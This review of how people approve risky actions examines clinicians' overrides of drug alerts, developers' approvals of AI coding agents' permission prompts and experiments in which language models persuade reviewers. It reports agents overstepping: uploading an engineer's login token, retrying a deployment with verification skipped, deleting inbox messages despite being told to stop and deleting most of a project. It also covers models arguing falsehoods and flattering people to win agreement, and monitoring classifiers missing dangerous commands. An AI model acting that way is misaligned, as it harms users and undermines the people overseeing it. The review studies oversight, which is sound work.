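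Promises of later action are the most common reasons for overriding interaction alerts. *Overrides of Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Primary Care Clinics* reports that prescribers chose "will monitor as recommended" in 47.9% of all 14,966 Boston overrides and "will adjust dose as recommended" in 17.8%. "Patient has already tolerated combination" came third, at 14.0%. In the Medina hospital described in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, the two promises together made up 60%.

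The habit also appears outside drug interactions. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert that prompted primary care doctors to treat high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 661 of 742 overrides (89%), the doctor promised to repeat the measurement, review the chart, talk to the patient or order a different dose. In some typed comments, doctors passed responsibility to another physician.

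Prescribers can only choose from the override reasons their software lists, and those lists are often poor. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers 2.8 million overrides of interaction alerts from ten American sites. The sites had 177 different coded reasons between them, with as few as 3 at one site and 100 at another. Half of the reasons (89) had nothing to do with drug interactions. A doctor who wanted to dismiss an interaction alert could select "Patient is NOT pregnant" or "Barrett's esophagus", usually because the site used one list for every kind of medication alert. Prescribers chose irrelevant reasons about 85,000 times.

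In 78% of the overrides that had a reason, prescribers said that they would monitor or take precautions, that the interaction was not clinically significant, or that the benefit outweighed the risk. This figure largely reflects one site, which required a reason for every override and supplied two-thirds of the data. At the eight sites where reasons were optional, prescribers gave one for between 8% and 82% of overrides.

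Wright and colleagues point out that choosing "will monitor" typically did not order any monitoring, so the prescriber had to close the alert, remember the test and order it separately. Only one site let prescribers act on such a promise from the alert itself, and only for a small number of interactions. Choosing "defer to pharmacist" does not necessarily notify the pharmacist either, so the prescriber can believe that someone else has taken over the decision when nobody has.

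Free text is no better when people type only to get past the box. In the two Saudi hospitals, clinicians made 13,461 free-text entries, and 68% were meaningless characters such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Fewer than 0.5% of overrides had a typed entry, though, so the menu choices matter more. Clinicians chose "physician approved override" for 43% of overrides and "no overridden reason selected" for 38%, so about four in five overrides came with no clinical reason. Grizzle, Mahmood and Ko (2007), in *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts*, likewise found that 53% of providers offered no clinical justification.

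An override can be appropriate even when the reason given for it is empty. Reviewers in the Saudi study still judged 79% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate. The Boston prescribers, by contrast, had to give a reason every time and usually gave a sensible one, but the charts often didn't support it. The stated reason therefore seems to be a poor guide to the quality of an override.

How well a reason holds up also depends on the danger the alert warns about. "Patient has tolerated this drug in the past" was the usual reason for overriding the Boston kidney alerts, and Cho and colleagues judged only 58 of 180 such overrides appropriate. A patient may take a drug for years without trouble and then lose kidney function, which makes the past experience much weaker evidence. The same reason is much stronger for a suspected allergy, but even there it can fail. Poly and colleagues describe a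 doctor who overrode an allergy alert for the antibiotic vancomycin because the patient had taken it before without a reaction, and the patient developed a patchy rash.

An override reason may be more informative when clinicians rarely choose it. In the intensive care study, only 22 of the 493 providers who overrode alerts chose "Inaccurate warning", and it accounted for 1% of overrides. Reviewers agreed with 83% of these overrides for allergy alerts and 70% for dose alerts. But by the study's strict standard, the providers were wrong every time they gave this reason for overriding a drug interaction alert.

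### How often overrides harm patients

Few researchers have checked what happened to the patients. Only 5 of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review measured adverse drug events (injuries caused by a medicine). *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues) reviewed 34 studies and found that most gave little or no information about actual harm. Almost a third of these studies took place in outpatient facilities, where there is less follow-up.

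All five studies that measured harm found more of it after inappropriate overrides. The most detailed figures come from the intensive care study in the first table above. Its researchers recorded 16.5 possible or definite adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjusting for age, sex and severity of illness, they found that the odds of an event were 6.14 times as high when the override was inappropriate. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with an extra 2.25 days in intensive care.

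The rates of 16.5 and 2.74 match simple averages across the five alert types, so 21 overrides of warnings about older patients count as much as roughly 1,800 overrides of interaction alerts. This weighting matters little, because the rates for interaction alerts alone were 11.4 and 2.0, which is nearly the same ratio.

The study's definition of harm is a more serious problem. Of the 56 events the researchers recorded, 52 were only possibly due to the drug. Thirty-six were heart tracings with an abnormally long QT interval, which raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm but is not itself an injury the patient would notice. The reviewers also considered the patient's QT interval before treatment when they judged whether the override was appropriate. A patient whose interval was already long was probably more likely both to have the override judged inappropriate and to meet the study's threshold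 for harm. Some of the sixfold difference may therefore come from how the study measured appropriateness and harm.

The one life-threatening event shows how hard it is to tell whether an override caused harm. The patient already had a long QT interval on arrival and was taking the antiviral ritonavir. A clinician overrode the alert and added trazodone, while the patient was also receiving quetiapine for agitation. The patient's heart stopped, and they died a few days later. The reviewers classed the override as a possible cause.

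*High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) studied about 16,000 drug interaction alerts in a hospital's newly installed record system. Providers overrode nearly 96% of them. They overrode 87% even for the most severe interactions, which the hospital had previously treated as hard stops. Reviewers judged only one of those 193 overrides (0.5%) appropriate.

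The study's overall figure of 45.4% appropriate understates how often overrides in this hospital were justified, because reviewers examined every override of the most severe alerts but only 371 of the 15,125 others. They judged 68.7% of those 371 appropriate, but almost none of the overrides of the most severe alerts. If each group counted in proportion to its real size, the overall share would be about 68%, so the typical override was defensible.

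Edrees and colleagues found 5.1 adverse events per 100 overrides. When the patient received the drug, an adverse event followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. This gap is much smaller than in intensive care, and small enough to show that reviewers' judgments of appropriateness predict harm only weakly.

In that study, the researchers found no adverse event from more than nine in ten inappropriate overrides. A doctor who wrongly dismisses a warning will usually see nothing go wrong, and may conclude that the warning was false. People who approve an AI agent's risky commands could easily reach the same conclusion if most of those commands do no damage.

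## How often do people approve dangerous actions by AI agents?

Developers approve almost every permission prompt from Claude Code. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. Users are much more critical of plans, in which the agent sets out how it would approach a whole task, and reject 39% of them.

The gap suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command to run the tests. A developer may reject a plan because they prefer a different database, and they then have only a short wait for a new one.

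### What a high approval rate can show

Approving 97% of requests is reasonable if at least 97% of them are harmless, which is plausible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public API, which developers use to build on its models, appeared irreversible. Its example is sending an email to a customer, which is usually harmless. The share of risky actions is probably higher among permission prompts, because Claude Code lets many harmless commands run without asking. But even if 2% of prompts were for dangerous actions, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%.

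The overall refusal rate depends on three quantities:

refusal rate = (d × c) + ((1 − d) × f)

Here d is the share of requests that are dangerous, and c and f are the shares of dangerous and harmless requests, respectively, that the reviewer refuses. Suppose that 1% of requests are dangerous and a reviewer approves 97% of all requests. The reviewer could be refusing every dangerous request and about 2% of the harmless ones. They could also be approving every dangerous request and refusing about 3% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they dislike the agent's approach. More than 3% of requests would have to be dangerous for the approval rate alone to prove that the reviewer approved any dangerous ones.

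Users' settings are better evidence that many of them don't want to judge each command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. The 97% figure counts only the prompts that users answered, so it leaves out all of these actions and understates how often an agent's actions go ahead without a person's objection.

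### A test with one dangerous command

Researchers can measure how many dangerous requests people catch only if they know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. The testers answered permission prompts while working in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

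Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode, and it blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
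|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the classifier alone. The developer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

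The testers' approval rate of 86% looks similar to override rates in hospitals, although hospital rates include overrides of both valid alerts and false alarms, while every check in this test was valid. The testers also seem to have needed no persuading, since the only change was to the text of the prompt.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Ray and colleagues would look for this kind of decline as a sign of fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the test couldn't measure whether any individual got worse. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the others. For example, someone who approves everything quickly will get through more prompts and would probably have missed the dangerous command at the start too.

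Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it accounts for only a small part of testers' failure to reject dangerous commands. They approved about 83% of these commands early in a session, before they had answered many prompts. Some may have brought a habit of approving prompts from other work, but shorter sessions would not have fixed that.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

With 1,053 testers, chance would move the figure by only about two percentage points in either direction. The larger uncertainty is whether people behave this way on their own projects.

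The testers had little to lose, because they were working on somebody else's code in an environment built for a study and wouldn't face the consequences of deleting their own company's database. They knew they were being assessed, but not on what. That could have made them more careful, but it could also have reassured them that nothing in the environment could do real damage, or encouraged them to finish the coding task quickly. Anthropic describes them as "professional testers" in its text and as "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces. The difference matters because a person who doesn't write software for a living may not recognise a destructive command.

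The test also probably made the danger easier to spot than it would be in practice, because Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous. The incidents in its internal log are less obvious. One agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster inside the company, and another, after a deployment failed a preliminary check, tried again with a flag that skipped verification. Both could pass for ordinary problem-solving. When Anthropic tried the classifier in March on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. It missed 11% in August, but the classifier had changed by then, so the difference may not be due only to the subtler commands.

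Anthropic also had a product to justify, since it published the test in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It designed the classifier, commissioned the study and chose the comparison. The article doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so we can't tell whether the 143 who blocked the command recognised the danger or just refused many prompts. A figure as low as 13.6% is still hard to dismiss, but the exact number is less certain than the sample size suggests.

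The test also provides little evidence about people who review carefully. In March, Anthropic described switching to auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action manually.

Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison has the advantage that people were working on their own projects, but they also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different habits and tasks. Neither percentage applies to unflagged sessions.

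### Smaller studies outside Anthropic

In two independent experiments, people approved fewer bad requests, but still many of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recruited American adults who did not work in the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them. The 34 people who had to approve each action separately allowed 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3%), while 94.1% of the necessary ones went ahead.

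An action can overreach without being dangerous, and the participants seem to have noticed the difference. They approved 88% of requests to call the airport and confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% of requests to post publicly that the user was travelling. They approved 35% of requests to permanently delete an old work timesheet, and the same share of requests to read bank transactions and to read private messages. Without the airport call, the overall approval rate falls to 32%.

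*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study with 80 volunteers. The 20 who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55.0%) and 110 of 120 harmless ones (91.7%).

| Study | Reviewers | How common bad requests were | Bad requests approved | Other requests approved |
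|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 6 in 12 | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Yan | 34 people outside software | 7 in 18 | 40.3% | 94.1% |

In both smaller studies, people approved bad requests much less often than good ones, so they were not just clicking through. Judging requests was their whole task, it lasted 20 minutes or less, and they met a bad request every two or three prompts. Anthropic's testers were trying to write code and met one bad request in a whole session. Daily work with an agent is more like Anthropic's test, which is a reason to expect real approval rates closer to Anthropic's figure. However, the studies also differ in their participants, their prompts and what they counted as bad, so the rarity of bad requests may account for only some of the gap.

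Some of the approvals in Hossain and colleagues' study reflected missing information more than inattention. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. A conventional prompt describes only the sending step, so even a careful reviewer would have no reason to refuse.

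People can also fail to notice that an agent is misleading them. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 303-person experiment in which participants in the basic condition noticed something wrong only 8.6% of the time.

### Neglect, or a different way of supervising?

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they more often let it act without approving each action. Anthropic's February study found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from 5% to about 9%. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop, and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

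Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each step in advance, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, approving fewer actions doesn't mean supervising less, and requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety.

Anthropic also mentions other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. The product started new users on manual approval at the time, so some of the change may only reflect people discovering the settings. A selection effect probably contributes too. The figures for automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users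 may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is cooler about the increase, noting that even experienced users leave more than 90% of work steps alone. That would be fine if nothing was wrong with those steps. The reasons for interrupting are more worrying. Anthropic had a model classify 500,000 interruptions, and the five most common reasons were:

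- supplying missing technical context or corrections (32%)
- the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%)
- having received enough help already (7%)
- wanting to take the next step oneself (7%)
- changing the requirements (5%)

Some of the corrections and some of the interruptions of an agent that was doing too much may have prevented harm. But people were mostly trying to get useful work out of a tool, so a rise in such interruptions is weak evidence that anyone is watching for dangerous actions.

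Interviews suggest both interpretations are partly right. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Some set limits before the agent starts, some follow it as it works, and some review the result afterwards. They sensibly adjust their scrutiny to the importance of the task and the possible consequences, but they also adjust it to time pressure, which doesn't affect how safe a command is. Salerno and colleagues warn software makers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

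Whether it is safe to replace approval with monitoring depends largely on whether the user can undo the damage. A developer who reviews the finished code can reject a bad edit, so checking every edit in advance adds little. But reviewing a session afterwards does not help if the agent has already published a password. Interrupting the agent can also fail. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. For irreversible actions, the change seems to reduce oversight unless something else blocks those actions first.

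### Approvals behind real incidents

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where developers report software problems. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated effect yet.

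Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports (36%). In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some products call "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. The two groups overlap slightly, and Zhong and colleagues argue that they are connected, because a long series of prompts that users can't interpret encourages them to approve everything.

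One report on uninformative prompts involved the command "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. In another example, Codex asked to run a dense one-line script that changed a word in a file outside the project folder. The prompt showed the script but not the change it would make, and included an option to never be asked again about that editing command.

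Turning off a safeguard for one job can cause harm later. A user of Cursor, another coding tool, disabled its protection against deletions so the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Among cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had recovered from the damage, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. In most cases where the user's awareness was known, the user noticed the harm immediately, but often too late to do much about it.

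These reports can't show how often people approve dangerous actions. Nobody files a report when a prompt works and the user refuses, and users are more likely to post on GitHub about losing a whole drive than a scratch file. More of the reports involve automatic approval than careless manual approval, but this doesn't prove that automatic approval is riskier, because the reports don't include how many sessions used each. They do show that people waive these checks in two different ways, neither of which the testers' 13.6% covers well. Users with automatic approval never see the dangerous command, and users with an uninformative prompt may read it closely and still not know what the command will do.

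## How persuasive must an AI be to change a reviewer's decision?

An AI agent can get a dangerous action past a reviewer without persuading anyone. Suppose an agent asks three developers to approve deleting old branches from a shared server. The first is distracted and clicks "yes" without reading the request. The second sees that the deletion would be hard to undo, but approves it because they assume the agent has checked the branches. The third is about to refuse, but approves after the agent explains that nobody has used the branches for a year.

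A reviewer may approve an AI's request without reading it, defer to the AI because they think it is competent, or be convinced by its argument. Only the last requires the AI to be persuasive. Deference requires little more than a good reputation, and a reviewer who doesn't read the request would have approved it without any explanation.

Researchers can separate the effects of deference and argument by changing what people see. If an AI recommends an answer without giving reasons, anyone who changes their answer to match is probably deferring. If a conversation changes more minds than a bare recommendation does, the arguments probably explain much of the difference. Approval without reading is harder to isolate. It may explain many of the approvals in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, where nobody argued for the dangerous command. But a tester who read the command and missed the danger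 would also have approved it, so the test can't distinguish the two. The persuasion experiments don't isolate approval without reading either, because they asked people to consider what the AI had written.

### Four experiments with an AI adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested deference and argument side by side. They gave participants 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth shrunk to the same size. Students in the first experiment got 49% of the questions right, about the same as guessing.

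Participants then discussed five of their answers with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer as effectively as it could, using false information if necessary. In the first four conversations, which established the model's track record, a helpful model argued for the correct answer every time, a mixed model half the time, and an unhelpful model never. In the fifth conversation the model always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

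In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. Their fifth question was one they had felt unsure about. On that question, the helpful model persuaded 95% of them, the mixed model 80% and the unhelpful model 61%. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of people this unsure would have switched by chance. Even so, most students followed the unhelpful model right after it had been wrong four times in a row. They later rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so they took its advice despite distrusting it.

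Experiment 2 was the same except that its 128 students never learned the correct answers. Between 88 and 90% of them switched, whichever model they had.

Experiment 3, with 420 students, is closer to the case of a reviewer who is right to refuse. The fifth question was now the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, and to have either a conversation or a bare hint. The hint was a single message stating which answer was correct, with no reasons. These are the shares who gave up their correct answer:

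| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Participants learned to discount a bad adviser when they received feedback, but without it, a model that had never been right still persuaded 48% of them to give up a correct answer they had felt almost certain about. Each figure comes from only about 50 people, so it could be off by about 14 points either way by chance, and the difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant.

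The table also lets us roughly separate the effect of deference from the effect of conversation. 17% of participants followed a hint and 42% followed a conversation, while about 3% would have switched by chance. Deference to a bare claim therefore accounts for about 14 points, and talking to the model adds another 25. This split is imprecise partly because the instructions described the hint as coming from "an experimental AI assistant" but called the conversation partner "an advisor", and the word "experimental" may have put some people off. A fluent conversation can also increase deference by making its source seem more competent, so the 25 points may include some deference.

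In the table, the 67% for the helpful model with feedback probably fits a person approving an agent's actions better than the 21%. The 21% requires a model that fails every time and feedback that exposes each failure, whereas most of an agent's requests are harmless, and a developer may have watched it produce working code for weeks. For risky approvals, though, the feedback may never arrive or may mislead, because bad approvals, like inappropriate overrides in hospitals, don't always cause visible harm.

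#### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, which included feedback, adults from an online panel received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. They ended up with the model's answer in 83% of conversations and the human's in 65%, including conversations in which they had agreed with the adviser from the start. In the fifth conversation, where the adviser always disagreed, a perfect record helped the model much more than it helped human advisers. The model persuaded participants 90% of the time with a perfect record and 55% with a mixed one, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers.

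The human advisers were not experts. They had answered the same questions and had to argue against their own answer about half the time. Their messages had a median length of 56 characters, compared with 237 for the model's.

#### Does it help to be right?

Jones and colleagues found that AI models were only somewhat more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood, which suggests that reviewers have limited natural protection against false arguments. Across the conversations in which the model's record could not distort the comparison, models won 81% of disagreements when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. Nearly all of this advantage came from confident participants. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the advantage at about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% sure of their answer and 17 points for people who were 90% sure.

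Human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time with true claims and 33% with false ones. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Bare hints were no more persuasive when true than when false, which suggests that people catch some falsehoods by talking them through.

However, confidence is an unreliable defence because people are often confident and wrong. Participants were at least 90% sure of about a fifth of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were incorrect.

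#### Who resisted best

Participants who were confident and correct resisted best. Those who said they enjoyed thinking hard about problems, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, also resisted somewhat more often. Scoring one standard deviation higher on this trait was associated with about 4 points less persuasion. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting, although they scored higher on the questions. This is weak evidence about real specialists, since only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced".

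Jones and colleagues also found that models that flattered the participant or made misleading statements succeeded more often. Because the researchers did not assign these tactics at random, a model may have been more likely to flatter people who were already starting to agree. GPT-4.5, the adviser in the first three experiments, sometimes gave up a false position under questioning. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then dropped the questions on which models conceded most.

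Participants were poor at telling why a model was wrong. Those who had seen the unhelpful model fail repeatedly thought it about equally likely that the model had made mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. A reviewer who cannot tell the difference might respond to a deceptive agent by explaining the task again.

All of these results come from trivia questions, with no reward for a right answer and no harm from a wrong one. A developer protecting a production database has more reason to resist an AI's arguments.

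### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) set AI a harder test than beating other participants at physics puzzles, by comparing it with people who persuade for a living or for sport. British participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader and rated it again. A control group talked to a chatbot about something else. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000.

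| Human persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

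The AI's lead over the coached debaters shrank to a tie when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. It normally answered in less than a second with about 294 words, and they limited it to about 55 words with a 92-second delay. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, since the share of false claims they had read was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

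*Just the Facts* (2026) tested the role of facts more directly, with people who believed in conspiracy theories. An AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments had much less effect than the standard version. An AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version. This is the clearest evidence that an argument's content can change minds, because every group talked to an AI and only its instructions differed.

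In *Just the Facts*, asking the AI to be brief halved its word count without detectably weakening its effect. This seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' result, but their limit was stricter. The brief AI in *Just the Facts* still made about two-thirds as many claims as the standard version, while the restricted AI in the debating study made only a third as many. Even that restricted AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion. So the small size of a permission prompt offers limited protection, especially when the agent's longer explanations appear just above it in the same window.

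An AI's claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. When instructed to use only accurate information, they became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. This suggests that a false case for approving a dangerous action depends heavily on false statements, some of which a reviewer could check, such as a claim that nobody has used the branches recently.

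### From opinions to approvals

Political studies could understate how easily an agent can sway a reviewer. People usually hold political views for years and share them with friends, while a reviewer may never have thought about the command on the screen before. Jones and colleagues found in every experiment that people who were less sure of an answer were easier to sway. Political studies could also overstate how easily reviewers are swayed, because a reviewer can sometimes check a claim about a server and can lose their own work by approving a bad command, whereas people usually face no immediate consequence for changing a political opinion.

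Average shifts also don't show how many decisions would change. If an AI moves people from 20 to 33 on a 100-point scale, they still oppose the policy. The share of people who switch sides is more useful here. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of participants who initially opposed their assigned policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

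Averages can also hide large differences between people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked participants for their opinion after each message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their opinion. The rest shifted by an average of about 44 points on a 100-point scale, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted partway back. The method sorts people into however many groups the researcher specifies, and the study had only 84 participants, so the division may be less sharp than it looks. But this drift would matter for approvals, because a reviewer who approves a command when most persuaded can't take the approval back after the command has run.

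For the same reason, it is little comfort that persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline is reassuring for an election held a year after a conversation, but it doesn't help when a deletion runs a second after a reviewer approves it.

Charitable giving is closer to an approval because it requires people to act. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. But the stakes were small and the cause was good, so the result doesn't show that an AI could as easily persuade people to do something they had reason to fear.

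#### Open and covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one openly persuasive conversation changed people's opinions far more than eight weeks of covert argument. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

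The covert chatbot may have had few chances to argue, since many people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared outside them.

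That reassurance doesn't apply to permission prompts. A voter can close the window or ask about something else, but a developer whose agent has stopped for approval has to answer before work can continue. The agent has the reviewer's attention on the question it needs answered. An approval request is therefore more like the open conversation, with its 21-point effect, than like eight weeks of occasional remarks.

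Knowing that an AI is trying to persuade them seems to help people resist it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on 60 British policy issues, disclosing the AI's persuasive intent reduced its effect by an estimated 2 points or more on every issue, while a simpler label did little. Reviewers know that an agent is requesting approval, but they may see its explanation as information from a colleague rather than an attempt to persuade them.

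### Doctors given wrong advice

Experiments on doctors suggest that expertise makes people harder to mislead about their own work, but that many doctors still follow wrong advice, sometimes even when it comes with no argument.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product a good reputation. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

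| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is almost pure deference, and the effect is far stronger than that of hints on Jones and colleagues' students. One likely reason is that the students had already committed to an answer they felt sure of, while the radiologists had to choose between neighbouring grades on a scale, where a confident suggestion can settle a close call. A reviewer who sees an unfamiliar command alongside the agent's description of it is arguably in the radiologists' position, whereas one who has already decided that the agent must not touch a certain folder is more like the students.

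Deference also seems to depend on how hard the advice is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more when an AI's output is difficult to verify independently, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often. The same review describes a simulated study in which 223 healthcare professionals were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI advice than with no AI advice.

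#### Advice from language models

Language models can give doctors reasons as well as an answer. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice for one randomly chosen group, while the other group's advice was error-free. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower, although it wrongly describes the trial as a comparison between AI and no AI.

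The doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. With no untrained group for comparison, the trial can't show whether training works, although AI-Rx takes it as proof that it doesn't. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found some benefit from a different kind of training. Some of its 274 participants took an interactive tutorial in which they played the part of a language model in training. An AI then tried to get participants to donate money, hand over money for no stated cause or choose a particular hotel. Its odds of success were 42% lower with those who had taken the tutorial than with those who had watched a video on the history of AI. The result only just reached statistical significance, so the true benefit could be close to zero.

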